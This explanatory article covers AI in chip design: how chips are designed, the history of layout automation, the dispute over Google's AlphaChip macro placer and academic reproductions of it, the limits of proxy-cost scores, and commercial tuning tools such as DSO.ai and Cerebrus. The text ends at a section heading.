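# AI in chip design, and whether people can make full use of advanced chips

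## How is a chip designed, and which steps were automated before AI?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches) and the metal wires between them. Designing one means turning a statement of what the chip should do into an exact drawing of every shape on every layer, from which a factory can print it. Chips now have too many transistors for engineers to do this unaided. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor due in 2026, has 320 billion, according to Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) in *The EDA Primer*. Engineers therefore use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a chip into a layout. Over the past few years, this software has come to include several forms of AI, and what they add depends on what the software could already do.

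Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for its own use, is a good example to follow through the design process. It is an accelerator, a chip built for one kind of computation, in this case the arithmetic of running language models for users. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Avcıoğlu (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom* that the chip company Broadcom contributed the silicon implementation and the networking, and that Celestica helps with boards and racks. TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs), reportedly makes the chip.

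OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a team sends the finished design to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about sixteen months because they start from the first hires. Both counts may be right. But according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*, such a chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, so sixteen months is the fairer comparison.

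### From specification to tested code

Chip design starts with planning. Programme managers decide what the chip is for, when it must ship and how much it must improve on its predecessor, and senior management approves the budget. The targets are stated in terms of power, performance and area (PPA). Power is the electricity the chip draws, performance is its speed, and area is the silicon it covers. Area largely determines the chip's cost, because a wafer (the disc on which a factory prints many chips at once) holds fewer large chips than small ones.

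Speed, power and area conflict in every gate, a small group of transistors that computes one logical function such as AND. A gate with stronger transistors switches faster, but it leaks more current and takes up more area. A higher supply voltage also speeds up switching but uses more power. A clock times the circuits, and each clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through the slowest chain of gates between two storage elements, called the critical path. If that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, a 5-gigahertz clock leaves no margin. Designers therefore use more power and area on the critical paths and save both elsewhere. Wong and colleagues report that Apple uses a fast type of cell for its high-performance processor cores and a denser, lower-power type for the rest of the chip.

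Next, architects choose the number and width of the arithmetic units, how much memory to put beside them, and what connects these parts. They simulate designs with different sizes and bandwidths to see which changes are worthwhile, a practice called design-space exploration. For Jalapeño, this led to an unusually large compute element next to high-bandwidth memory.

Engineers then describe the chip's behaviour in code at the register-transfer level (RTL). The code specifies which data move between which storage elements at each tick of the clock, and what arithmetic happens on the way. In most large designs, only 20–30% of the RTL is new, and the rest is blocks that the company reuses or licenses, such as memory controllers.

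Wong and colleagues estimate that verification, the check that the code meets the specification, takes up to 70% of the project's effort. Engineers define which inputs are legal, and a simulator feeds the design millions of random legal inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. A full round of tests on a complex chip can use thousands of processor-core hours. For smaller blocks, software can prove that a property holds for every possible input, but wide arithmetic circuits exceed its capacity. Of the planned cases, 90% finish quickly, but the rest can take weeks of specially written tests. When no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

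Programmers can boot an operating system on a chip's design months before the chip is made. They load the RTL onto banks of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), which run the design about a thousand times faster than software simulation does.

### From code to layout

After the freeze, software makes most of the individual decisions. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a network of gates. It picks each gate from the foundry's library of standard cells, which are ready-drawn layouts of equal height that fit together in rows. A library for a leading process holds tens of thousands of cells, many of which are the same gate in different strengths. A separate tool then proves that the gates and the RTL compute the same thing.

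Floorplanning determines where the large blocks go. Some of these blocks are macros, which are pre-designed pieces such as memory arrays. Engineers place them by hand or with a placement program. Software then positions millions of standard cells around them, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and draws the wires through 10 to 19 layers of metal. The industry calls the positioning and wiring "place and route."

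Each run is fairly short. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) used three open test designs with 133 to 324 macros. Human experts placed the macros in under 12 hours per design. A commercial placer from the EDA company Cadence took three minutes to two hours on the 45-nanometre versions. The calendar time goes into repeating steps, because a signal that arrives late can force engineers to revise the floorplan or even the RTL, which adds weeks.

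Results from the smallest of those designs, a processor core named Ariane, show why one measurement is not enough to rank layouts. The commercial placer's version had 13% less wire than the human expert's, but it drew 2% more power, its cells covered 3% more area, and its signals' total lateness was about four times as large. Optimisation programs still need a score they can compute quickly, so they commonly combine wire length with measures of crowding into a "proxy cost". A layout that scores well on it can still perform poorly after routing.

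The last stage before tape-out is signoff. Software checks the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages, and confirms that the layout matches the intended circuit. It also checks that signals arrive on time in hot and cold conditions and that every region gets enough voltage. Engineers clear any remaining violations.

### From tape-out to product

The foundry turns the design file into masks, the stencils for printing each layer. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Fabrication then takes between eight weeks and four months, though a customer can pay for priority and save several weeks. Engineers put the first samples on test boards and look for faults. The first version rarely goes on sale, and repairing it requires new masks for at least some layers and adds months, so most teams budget for a repair. Engineers also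 run samples hot for 72 to 168 hours on average so that weak ones fail early. The maker then sorts the good chips by speed, tests them in complete systems and raises production volume.

By June 2026, samples of Jalapeño were running language models in the laboratory at their target speed and power, with first deployment planned for the end of the year. Sixteen months from the middle of 2024 puts tape-out in the autumn of 2025, so even this quick project will have taken about a year to get from a finished design to first deployment. Faster design tools cannot shorten manufacturing, though better ones may prevent errors that would require a second manufacturing run.

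### How hand drawing ended

Until the Intel 8080 of 1974, a processor with 6,000 transistors, engineers sketched layouts on graph paper and technicians cut them out of red film with knives. Software for placing and routing simple, regular kinds of chip dates back to 1967, according to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*, but Intel's processor teams adopted such tools only in the 1980s. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, an insider account by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), describes the change. For the 80286 of 1982, engineers wrote RTL and then translated most of it into transistors by hand. For the 386, with 275,000 transistors, they used university software to simplify much of the control logic and place its cells. For the 486 of 1989, they used a system that produced the finished layout from RTL with no manual schematics, which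 let a team of about 100 people handle four times as many transistors as the 386 had.

That system covered only control logic. Designers still laid out the datapath, the regular circuitry that does the arithmetic, by hand on the 486 and the 1993 Pentium, because they could pack it more tightly than software could. The Pentium's layout staff also had a new symbolic editor but kept drawing shapes the old way. Some training and a few supporting tools then tripled their output within weeks.

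Commercial synthesis spread in the same period. Synopsys, now one of the three large EDA companies, released Design Compiler in 1987 according to Wong and colleagues, or in 1988 according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. So nobody has drawn a whole leading processor by hand for about four decades, although hand-drawn parts lasted longer. The handwork that remains is mostly in library cells, which specialists still design, and in analogue circuits, which are far less automated than digital ones, as Kahng (2022) points out in *VLSI Physical Design*. His timeline of the field places the first annealing algorithms between 1975 and 1985 and machine learning only from 2020.

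### Simulated annealing

For the 386, Intel used TimberWolf, a placement program from Berkeley based on simulated annealing, a method that researchers still test AI placement against. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) took the idea from physics, where a melt forms an orderly crystal if it cools slowly but freezes with defects if it cools fast. The program starts from any arrangement and computes a score, for instance wire length plus a penalty for crowding, where lower is better. It then tries a small random change, such as swapping two blocks. If the score falls, the program keeps the change. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is called the temperature. At T = 1, it keeps a change that adds one unit to the score 37% of the time; at T = 0.1, about once in 22,000 tries. The program lowers T in slow stages,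 so it accepts many bad changes early on and almost none at the end. Without the bad changes, it would stop at the first arrangement that no single change improves.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues split a processor of about 5,000 gates between two chips and tried to minimise the connections each chip would need. When they accepted only improvements, each chip needed about 700 connections. Annealing reduced this to 353 and 321. They also rearranged 98 chips on an IBM mainframe module. After 250,000 attempted swaps, which took 12 minutes of computing, the estimated wire length was about 10% shorter than in the original design. *The TimberWolf Placement and Routing Package* (Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1985) reported area savings of 15 to 62% over existing layout programs on industrial circuits.

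Annealing has since improved. The version by Cheng and colleagues runs 80 searches in parallel on one server. Nine times during a run, it replaces all the other layouts with copies of the eight best, and it finishes within 12 hours.

### Four kinds of automation

People now use "AI" to mean at least four different things in chip design, and it helps to separate them by what the program produces.

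Conventional optimisation, which includes synthesis, routing and annealing, produces the circuit or the layout. People wrote its rules, and it generally carries nothing over from one design to the next. It is sometimes marketed as AI, but it is decades older than the current wave of AI.

Machine learning can tune existing chip design programs by choosing their settings, without replacing them. Its output is a list of options for the next run, based on the results of earlier runs. The large EDA vendors released products of this sort in the early 2020s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

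Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying options and having the results scored, can also build a layout directly. The program then outputs a set of positions. Google's AlphaChip, for example, places macros one at a time and is scored by the proxy cost. Some tuning products also use reinforcement learning, so the term alone does not show that a tool builds layouts.

Language-model agents write RTL or tests, run the EDA tools, read the reports, change the design and run everything again. Engineers still decide what chip to build.

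Companies often don't make clear which of these kinds of tools they used. OpenAI says AI helped Jalapeño reach tape-out in nine months by exploring implementations and shortening the loops of design, measurement and verification. That could describe tuning software as well as agents, and conventional tools were also used in the same loops.

Chip designers have long needed more automation. According to Kahng's figures, the number of transistors on a chip grows by about 41% a year, while the number that one designer can handle in a year grows by about 21%. At those rates, filling a chip would take nearly five times as many person-years after a decade. In the 1980s, synthesis and annealing helped Intel keep up with this growth. Does progress in hardware now depend in the same way on learned tuning, learned placement and language-model agents, or would conventional tools and more engineers be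 enough? And since programs seldom keep a chip's arithmetic units fully busy, can people use the faster chips that result?

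## Does AI place the parts of a chip better than engineers and older algorithms?

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to have a learning program place a chip's macros. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in a preprint in April 2020 and in *Nature* in June 2021. They claimed it took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat human ones on power, performance and area. Existing methods took several weeks and needed human experts, according to Google's blog post about the preprint, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

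Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI processors. But when academics ran Google's code on open designs, human experts and conventional programs usually produced better layouts. Both results may be right, because Google and the academics mostly tested different chips and compared the AI with different methods.

### How AlphaChip builds a layout

AlphaChip starts from a netlist, a list of a circuit's components and the connections between them. Nearly all the components are standard cells. There are too many to place one at a time, so a conventional partitioning program first groups them into clusters. In Google's public test design, a 7-nanometre version of the Ariane core, 83,000 cells form 799 clusters, and the 133 macros stay separate. AlphaChip also lays a grid over the chip and puts each macro at the centre of a grid cell, so the number of possible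 positions is finite.

Next, a graph neural network processes the netlist as a graph, which is a set of points (components) joined by lines (wires). It computes a list of numbers for each component and adjusts the list according to the component's neighbours, so two memory blocks of the same size get different numbers if they connect to different components. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, this network lets AlphaChip generalise from one chip to another.

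A second network, the policy, gives every permitted grid cell a probability for the next macro. AlphaChip picks a cell accordingly, places the macro there and moves on to the next one. Once all the macros have positions, a conventional method finds places for the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does AlphaChip compute a score:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

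Wirelength is an estimate of how much wire the layout will need. Density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and congestion measures how heavily the wires will use the routing tracks. Cheng and colleagues weighted these measures in their tests. The default weight for density was 1.0, but Google engineers advised them to use 0.5.

The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, so a layout with a lower cost gets a higher reward. AlphaChip gets this reward only after it places the last macro, which on Ariane means one score for 133 decisions. Training makes the choices that preceded good scores more likely, but one score gives little information about which of the 133 choices were good. The program therefore needs many practice layouts. For the *Nature* paper, Google ran 512 jobs in parallel to generate them and used 16 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for training neural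 networks) to update the networks.

Simulated annealing, a much simpler method, can minimise the same score. But it starts afresh on every chip, while a neural network can carry over what it learned on earlier ones. Google's case for AlphaChip rests largely on this advantage. Before using AlphaChip on a new block (a section of a chip that engineers lay out separately), Google trains it on blocks from earlier generations of its AI accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), including memory controllers and network blocks. Google calls this step pre-training.

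*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that the main results in *Nature* came from a policy pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours. On Ariane, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one reached in six. The claim of "under six hours" therefore excludes pre-training time. Excluding it is reasonable for a company that can reuse the pre-trained policy on many blocks, but less so for someone with one chip to lay out.

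### What Google has built with it

Google sent AlphaChip's first ten layouts to the factory in August 2020 as part of TPU v5e. Fifteen more followed in TPU v5p in September 2021, and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. By March 2024, Google had also adopted seven for Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor. Goldie and colleagues report these dates and counts, and add that Google has used AlphaChip in other hardware they cannot yet disclose. MediaTek, a large chip designer in Taiwan, has said it extended the method for its most advanced chips.

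The newest disclosure is less detailed than the earlier ones. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, Marini (2025) writes for Google that AlphaChip generated superior layouts for "the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood", the seventh generation. She does not say how many blocks AlphaChip placed or how much better the layouts were.

The Decoder reports that AlphaChip's layouts for TPU v5e had 3.2% less wire than those of human experts. Goldie and colleagues say that this margin grew with each chip generation, as did the share of blocks AlphaChip placed. A few per cent less wire is a modest but real gain, because shorter wires generally save power and time. The 3.2% figure is an average, however. If it covers only the blocks where Google adopted AlphaChip's layouts, and engineers kept their own wherever those were better, it overstates AlphaChip's advantage. People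 still do most of the work. Google and MediaTek both use AlphaChip for a limited set of blocks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*.

Google's best evidence is a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers each produced layouts for every block. The engineer responsible for the block then ranked the anonymous layouts using only the final quality measures, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned where each layout came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial tools.

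The procedure was careful and used final measures instead of the proxy cost. But Google ran it on confidential blocks, and its licence agreements with the vendors forbid it to publish the full comparison, so nobody outside Google can repeat it. Google also trains AlphaChip on this kind of circuit, TPU blocks, so pre-training should help most here. A good result on them may not carry over to another company's processor core.

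### How the dispute unfolded

The first reactions in 2021 were favorable. *Nature* published a companion comment by Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who later became one of AlphaChip's main critics. According to The Stack, he suggested that the method might sustain Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

The first challenge came from a separate group inside Google. In a 2022 manuscript titled "Stronger Baselines", the group claimed that a properly built annealing program outperformed the *Nature* method. Google declined to publish the manuscript, but it circulated anyway. Goldie and colleagues write that an internal committee found that the manuscript's experiments did not support its conclusions, and that they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the manuscript's annealing results.

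Cheng, Kahng and three colleagues presented their own tests at a conference in 2023. Google had released most of its code by then, but it supplied the component that computes the proxy cost and the one that positions the clusters only as finished programs whose workings outsiders could not read. The San Diego group worked out what these did and wrote its own versions. In its tests, too, annealing and human experts generally did better than AlphaChip. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then drew on the manuscript and the conference paper for a "meta-analysis", which he posted in June 2023 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He also accused the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking and misreporting, which they deny.

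*Nature* announced an investigation of the paper in September 2023 and closed it in April 2024. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting. In September 2024, the journal published an addendum in which the original authors described their methods in more detail, and Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The addendum upheld the paper, but it was not an independent test.

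In *That Chip Has Sailed*, published in November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean argued that the San Diego group had not really tested their method, because it had skipped pre-training. The group had also used 26 parallel jobs instead of 512 and eight GPUs instead of 16, and had stopped training on several designs before the results levelled off. It had used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Factories often print a layer in several passes on these newer processes, so wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The weights in the proxy cost might therefore need adjusting for older processes.

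Almost everyone in this dispute worked on AlphaChip or on something that competes with it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean invented AlphaChip. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, an academic placer that AlphaChip beat, according to the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues write that Markov did not disclose in his meta-analysis that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" and held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

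### The tests run again

The San Diego group then repeated its experiments to address these objections, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the results in December 2025. The group tested nine cases, using three open designs (Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPoolGroup) on each of three processes. The smallest process was an academic model of a 7-nanometre one. This time, the researchers fine-tuned Google's pre-trained AlphaChip as well as training it from scratch. They allowed up to twice as many training rounds as Google suggests, and they restarted runs that failed to settle.

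The San Diego group raised the number of parallel jobs to 256 but stayed with eight GPUs, both still half of what Google had used. They argue that this makes training slower without making the layouts worse, and they cite a 2022 paper from Google's own team that recommends eight GPUs. Goldie and colleagues had cited the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts. The paper does report such a result, but that experiment used at most eight GPUs, so it doesn't show that 16 would beat eight. On Google's public version of Ariane, the San Diego group's run of AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published example. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's results on that design.

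Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. But after routing, Cadence's commercial placer had the shortest wires in eight cases. Human experts mostly beat AlphaChip on the final measures for the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPoolGroup. However, AlphaChip's signals were less late in total than annealing's in more than half of the cases.

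Pre-training made less difference than Google had reported. On all three versions of Ariane, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with it as without it. Pre-training did help on a 532-macro design that the researchers made from four copies of Google's Ariane. Training from scratch failed on that design, while Google's pre-trained version reached a proxy cost of 0.707 after 189 hours and annealing reached 0.693 in ten hours.

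The researchers also found AlphaChip's training erratic. One run could work and another fail even on the same machine, with the same design and random seed. They could pre-train it on three or four variants of MemPoolGroup, but training broke down when they used five or seven. Either Google's published method is fragile, or it leaves out something that Google's engineers know how to do.

Cheng and colleagues list the objections to their earlier paper and mark each one as fully answered, which is a little generous. The academic 7-nanometre process is only a model of a commercial one. Google's public Ariane file lacks the timing data that a full layout needs, so on that design they could compare only the proxy cost and estimated wire length. They did not adjust the weights for each process, although Google engineers had recommended this. At one reviewer's suggestion, they also tested a newer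 variant of AlphaChip that places the clusters with a better program, which Google now recommends. They left this variant out of the journal version after the reviewers advised against including it. The new tests are therefore a good check on the 2021 method but a weaker one on whatever Google uses today.

Goldie and colleagues had also objected to the comparison with Cadence's placer, because its code is secret and might build on AlphaChip. In response, the San Diego group ran a 2019 version of the placer on the 7-nanometre Ariane. That version's layout needed 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, though its signals were somewhat later in total. Cadence's software also did the routing for every layout in the study, which might favour a layout from its own placer. But that would not explain why AlphaChip also lost to human experts.

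### One processor, four layouts

The proxy cost can be a poor guide to the final result, as it is for BlackParrot, an open processor with four cores and 220 macros. The table gives Cheng and colleagues' figures for the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot. AlphaChip in the table is the version that Google pre-trained. A signal is late if it arrives after the clock tick that should capture it, and total lateness is the sum of how late the signals are across the circuit.

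| Layout | Proxy cost | Final wire (metres) | Latest signal (picoseconds late) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Power (milliwatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 | 4,512 |
| AlphaChip | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 | 4,569 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 | 4,429 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 | 4,470 |

The rows run from the best proxy cost to the worst. The bottom two rows beat the top two on wire, power and timing. The design was meant to run with a clock cycle of 1.3 nanoseconds, or 769 megahertz, but none of the layouts reaches that speed. If each layout's cycle were just long enough for its latest signal to arrive, the human expert's layout, which has the worst proxy cost, would be the fastest at about 716 megahertz. Cadence's would reach about 693, and AlphaChip's and annealing's about 654.

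The separate terms of the score explain why. Both layouts have the same wirelength term, 0.054, so the whole gap between their scores, 1.263 for the human and 0.878 for annealing, comes from density and congestion. The human expert crowded the parts together more. Crowding is harmful if the router cannot fit the wires in, but here it fit them in without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the formula heavily penalized the expert's layout for a problem that did not occur.

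Density and congestion make up more than nine-tenths of the score in all four rows, which makes the score a poor guide for an optimiser. Cadence's wirelength term is about a quarter lower than AlphaChip's (0.050 against 0.066), but this improves the score by only 0.016. AlphaChip could gain as much by lowering its density term by about 4%. The formula also leaves out timing. Two layouts can need the same amount of wire even if only one has its long wires on the critical path, where delays do harm.

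Google's point about older processes has some merit here, since lighter penalties for crowding would have brought the human expert's score closer to the others. But the academic 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot shows the same pattern. The human layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908), yet it needed 27% less wire and had a quarter of the total lateness.

The methods differ even more in computing time. Following the *Nature* paper, Cheng and colleagues count one GPU as ten ordinary processors. By that measure, AlphaChip used 336 processors for 64 hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, or about 21,500 CPU-hours. Annealing used about 900 CPU-hours, and Cadence's placer used 2.6. RePlAce ran for 19 minutes on a single processor, and its current version still produced a layout with less wire and less lateness than AlphaChip's.

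At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, AlphaChip's run would cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36, both trivial compared with the price of a set of masks. The difference in running time matters more, because repeated revisions are easier with annealing, which takes 20 minutes, than with AlphaChip, which takes more than two and a half days. Google's larger setup would shorten AlphaChip's run, but not to minutes.

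### Where a lower score stops helping

BlackParrot could be an unlucky case, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy cost predicts the final result. They ran place and route on 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the layouts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wire length, 0.32 with power and only 0.09 with total lateness.

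These coefficients mean that, between any two of the 30 layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost also has less wire about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Total lateness also ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds over nine training runs from scratch on this design, even though the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965.

Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this test, which also found weak correlations. They pointed out that most of the correlations were at least positive, and that language models also train on a noisy proxy, predicting the next word in a text. They also objected that the test covered only layouts with low proxy costs. This last objection is statistically sound, because almost any measure looks less informative within a narrow range of good layouts than across the full range, and the proxy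 cost may well help an optimiser avoid terrible layouts. But an optimiser's final steps involve choosing among good layouts, and AlphaChip and annealing also compete within that narrow range.

Proxy cost leaves out timing, which weakens the case for annealing too. On BlackParrot, annealing had the best proxy cost of all but about twice AlphaChip's total lateness. Its six wins out of nine show that it is better at minimising proxy cost and needs less computing, but not that it makes better chips. A more powerful optimiser of either kind would not fix the omission.

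### Learning the score from experts

*Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) reviews several of the many learned placers that researchers have proposed since 2021. DeepPR (2021) uses feedback from the later steps of cell placement and routing. MaskPlace (2022) addresses the problem of the single late reward by scoring each macro by how much wire it adds when placed. ChiPFormer (2023) learns from stored layouts before it tries any of its own. EfficientPlace (2024) combines reinforcement learning with a tree search.

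Most of these programs still train mainly on wirelength. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei blame the reward for learned placers falling short of human experts. Experts also care about things nobody has managed to put into a good formula, such as leaving no awkward gaps between macros. But companies have plenty of finished expert layouts, so the team tried to learn the reward from those.

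The researchers took one design from each of two benchmark sets and obtained 50 expert-assisted layouts. A finished layout does not record the order in which the expert placed the macros, so they assumed one and replayed the layout as a series of decisions, each pairing a partial layout with the expert's position for the next macro. They then trained a reward model in two ways. In the first, the model learns to give the expert's position a higher reward than a random legal one. Developers use the same technique to train chatbots on human preferences. In the second, the model is trained on the whole series of decisions to find a reward under which the expert's choices would have been the best ones. Finally, they used the learned reward to train an ordinary placement program with MaskPlace's network.

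To check the reward models, Chen and colleagues mixed each expert position with random alternatives and counted how often the model ranked the expert's first. On superblue1, one of the two training designs, MaskPlace's wirelength reward did so only 12% of the time, so the experts were not simply minimising wire at each step. The model trained on comparisons scored 100%, and the one trained on whole series scored 78%. But the comparison model had largely memorised its examples. On superblue18, a quite different circuit, it scored 9%, no better than a random model, while the model trained on whole series scored 38%.

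The model trained on whole series also gave the better layouts overall. On seven circuits it had not been trained on, its layouts used 9% less wire than MaskPlace's on average and had 80% less horizontal overflow (demand for wiring that exceeds the space). In how late the latest signal arrived, it was only average among the five programs compared.

The title's "expert-level" describes a goal more than a result. Chen and colleagues report human results only for the two designs that supplied training data, and even there the experts did better on most measures. On a version of Ariane, total lateness was 2,767 nanoseconds for the expert, 3,067 for the better of the two learned rewards and 3,760 for MaskPlace. MaskPlace's reward worked as intended, since its layout had the least wire of the three, but its signals were the slowest. A reward learned from experts captures some of what the wirelength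 formula misses, but it will also pass on the experts' habits, including any bad ones, which may limit how far such a program can surpass them.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiversePlace*, accept that the quick proxy score is flawed and rely on it less. Their program keeps a small collection of layouts with competitive wirelength but different macro positions, and leaves the final choice to later design steps. This approach fits the findings on Ariane, where layouts with nearly the same proxy cost varied sixfold in total lateness. An engineer can route several of the program's layouts and pick the one with the best real timing, but this requires the extra routing that proxy scores were invented to avoid.

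### Production use and public tests

Google's chips show that AlphaChip works on real blocks and modern processes, at least when used by the people who built it. The TPU programme costs billions of dollars, and Goldie and colleagues write that its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts scored better than those of human experts. The engineers could have used their own layouts, but they sent AlphaChip's to the factory for successive generations of the chip.

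Using AlphaChip in production cannot show that another tool would have done worse. Testing that would require AlphaChip, a current commercial placer and an expert to each lay out the same block, followed by a comparison of the final timing and power. Google has this comparison for 20 blocks as of 2020, but both AlphaChip and commercial placers have changed since then.

Even Markov thinks placement programs now routinely outperform human designers, as he told Tom's Hardware in May 2026 for *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. He questions whether "something that works in five cases works in general". His first claim also calls for caution, because the human expert's layout of BlackParrot had the best timing.

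A public benchmark could settle much of this dispute if it included recent designs with full timing data and some blocks no one had trained on. Each team would run its own tool, since every side has accused another of running a method badly or using an outdated version. A neutral group would then route all the layouts and compare the finished results rather than proxy costs. The main obstacle is secrecy. Goldie and colleagues know of no open benchmark for the most advanced processes, and commercial licences often forbid publishing comparisons.

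Some of the materials for a public test already exist. Cadence now allows researchers to publish the scripts that run its tools. The San Diego group put its designs, code and results online after Goldie and colleagues complained that they had asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 paper. Google could run its current AlphaChip on those designs and publish the layouts so that anyone could route them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no other group that had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

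## What else has AI changed in chips that were manufactured?

AlphaChip handles one step of the layout. Chip companies have probably sent more designs to the factory with the help of tuning programs than with AlphaChip. These programs only choose the settings of conventional software. AI has also designed small arithmetic circuits that appear thousands of times on a chip, and OpenAI used AI on several parts of Jalapeño. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that sell the tools or build the chips.

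### Programs that choose the settings

Place-and-route software has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells. Engineers traditionally pick some values, run the software overnight, look at the result and try again. According to *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML* (Cutress, 2021), this normally takes a team several months. Synopsys sells DSO.ai, which automates this process, and Cadence launched a rival, Cerebrus, in July 2021.

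An engineer gives Cerebrus a design and a target, such as the lowest power at 2 gigahertz. The program starts a batch of runs with different settings. When they finish, it reads the power, performance and area of each layout, and reinforcement learning makes the settings that worked well more likely in the next batch. According to Cadence, Cerebrus needs 50 to 200 iterations if it starts untrained. At one run a night, 100 runs would take more than three months, but 20 servers in parallel could do them in five nights. Cerebrus can also reuse what it learned on an earlier design with a similar structure and the same manufacturing process. It uses small, specialised neural networks, which Cadence distinguishes from large language models.

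These programs have a better score to work with than AlphaChip does because they measure layouts that the conventional software has produced, but producing those layouts takes computing time. Some of the benefit may come simply from making more runs. Anyone who tries 200 combinations of settings and keeps the best will usually beat an engineer who had time for 20. Measuring what the learning adds would require a comparison with 200 random combinations, which neither Synopsys's announcement nor Cadence's case studies include. A chip company may not care where the benefit comes from, as long as the computing costs less than the engineers' time.

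Synopsys (2023) announced that customers had completed the first 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai, and reported that productivity had more than tripled and total power had fallen by up to 25%. Cadence claims over 1,000 tape-outs, but I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design* shows that this number includes its AI assistants and verification platform as well as Cerebrus. The counts are good evidence that companies find the tools useful, but weak evidence of how much the tools help, since a chip presumably counts whether the tool tuned one block or all of them.

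A buyer can't work out the average saving from the 25% figure alone. "Up to" gives the best result among many customers, and the best of 100 results can be far from the average. If savings followed a bell curve with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the best of 100 chips would save about 25%. The best chip would also save about 25% if the average were 15% and the standard deviation were 4 points.

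Averaging the published gains would not help either, because each has its own baseline, as in the two Cadence case studies that Cutress reports. In the first, one engineer used Cerebrus for ten days on a 5-nanometre mobile processor. The result ran at 3.5 gigahertz, 420 megahertz faster than the best hand-tuned design, and used 62 milliwatts less power, a saving of 3%. The time saving was measured against a prediction that the work would take almost a dozen engineers several months. In the second, Cerebrus cut leakage power by 17% on a 12-nanometre processor core with a fixed speed of 2 gigahertz.

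The 3% and 17% reductions can't be meaningfully compared or averaged because they measure different things. The 3% is a reduction in the first chip's total power, while the 17% is a reduction in the second chip's leakage, which is only the part of the power that a circuit loses even when nothing switches. The first chip also became about 14% faster, and its designers could have given up some of that speed to save more power.

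In Synopsys's own example from SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, DSO.ai reduced the area of the cells by 15%, but the die (the finished piece of silicon) shrank by only 5%. These figures would fit if the cells took up about a third of the die and the rest stayed the same size. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that a 5% smaller die yields about 5% more chips per wafer, which saves millions of dollars at high volume.

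A large productivity gain in one design task may shorten the whole project only a little. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, told Synopsys that it had more than tripled its productivity in exploring power, performance and area options for a new processor core. If that exploration took up a tenth of a project, doing it three times as fast would shorten the project by about 7%.

### An adder as a graph

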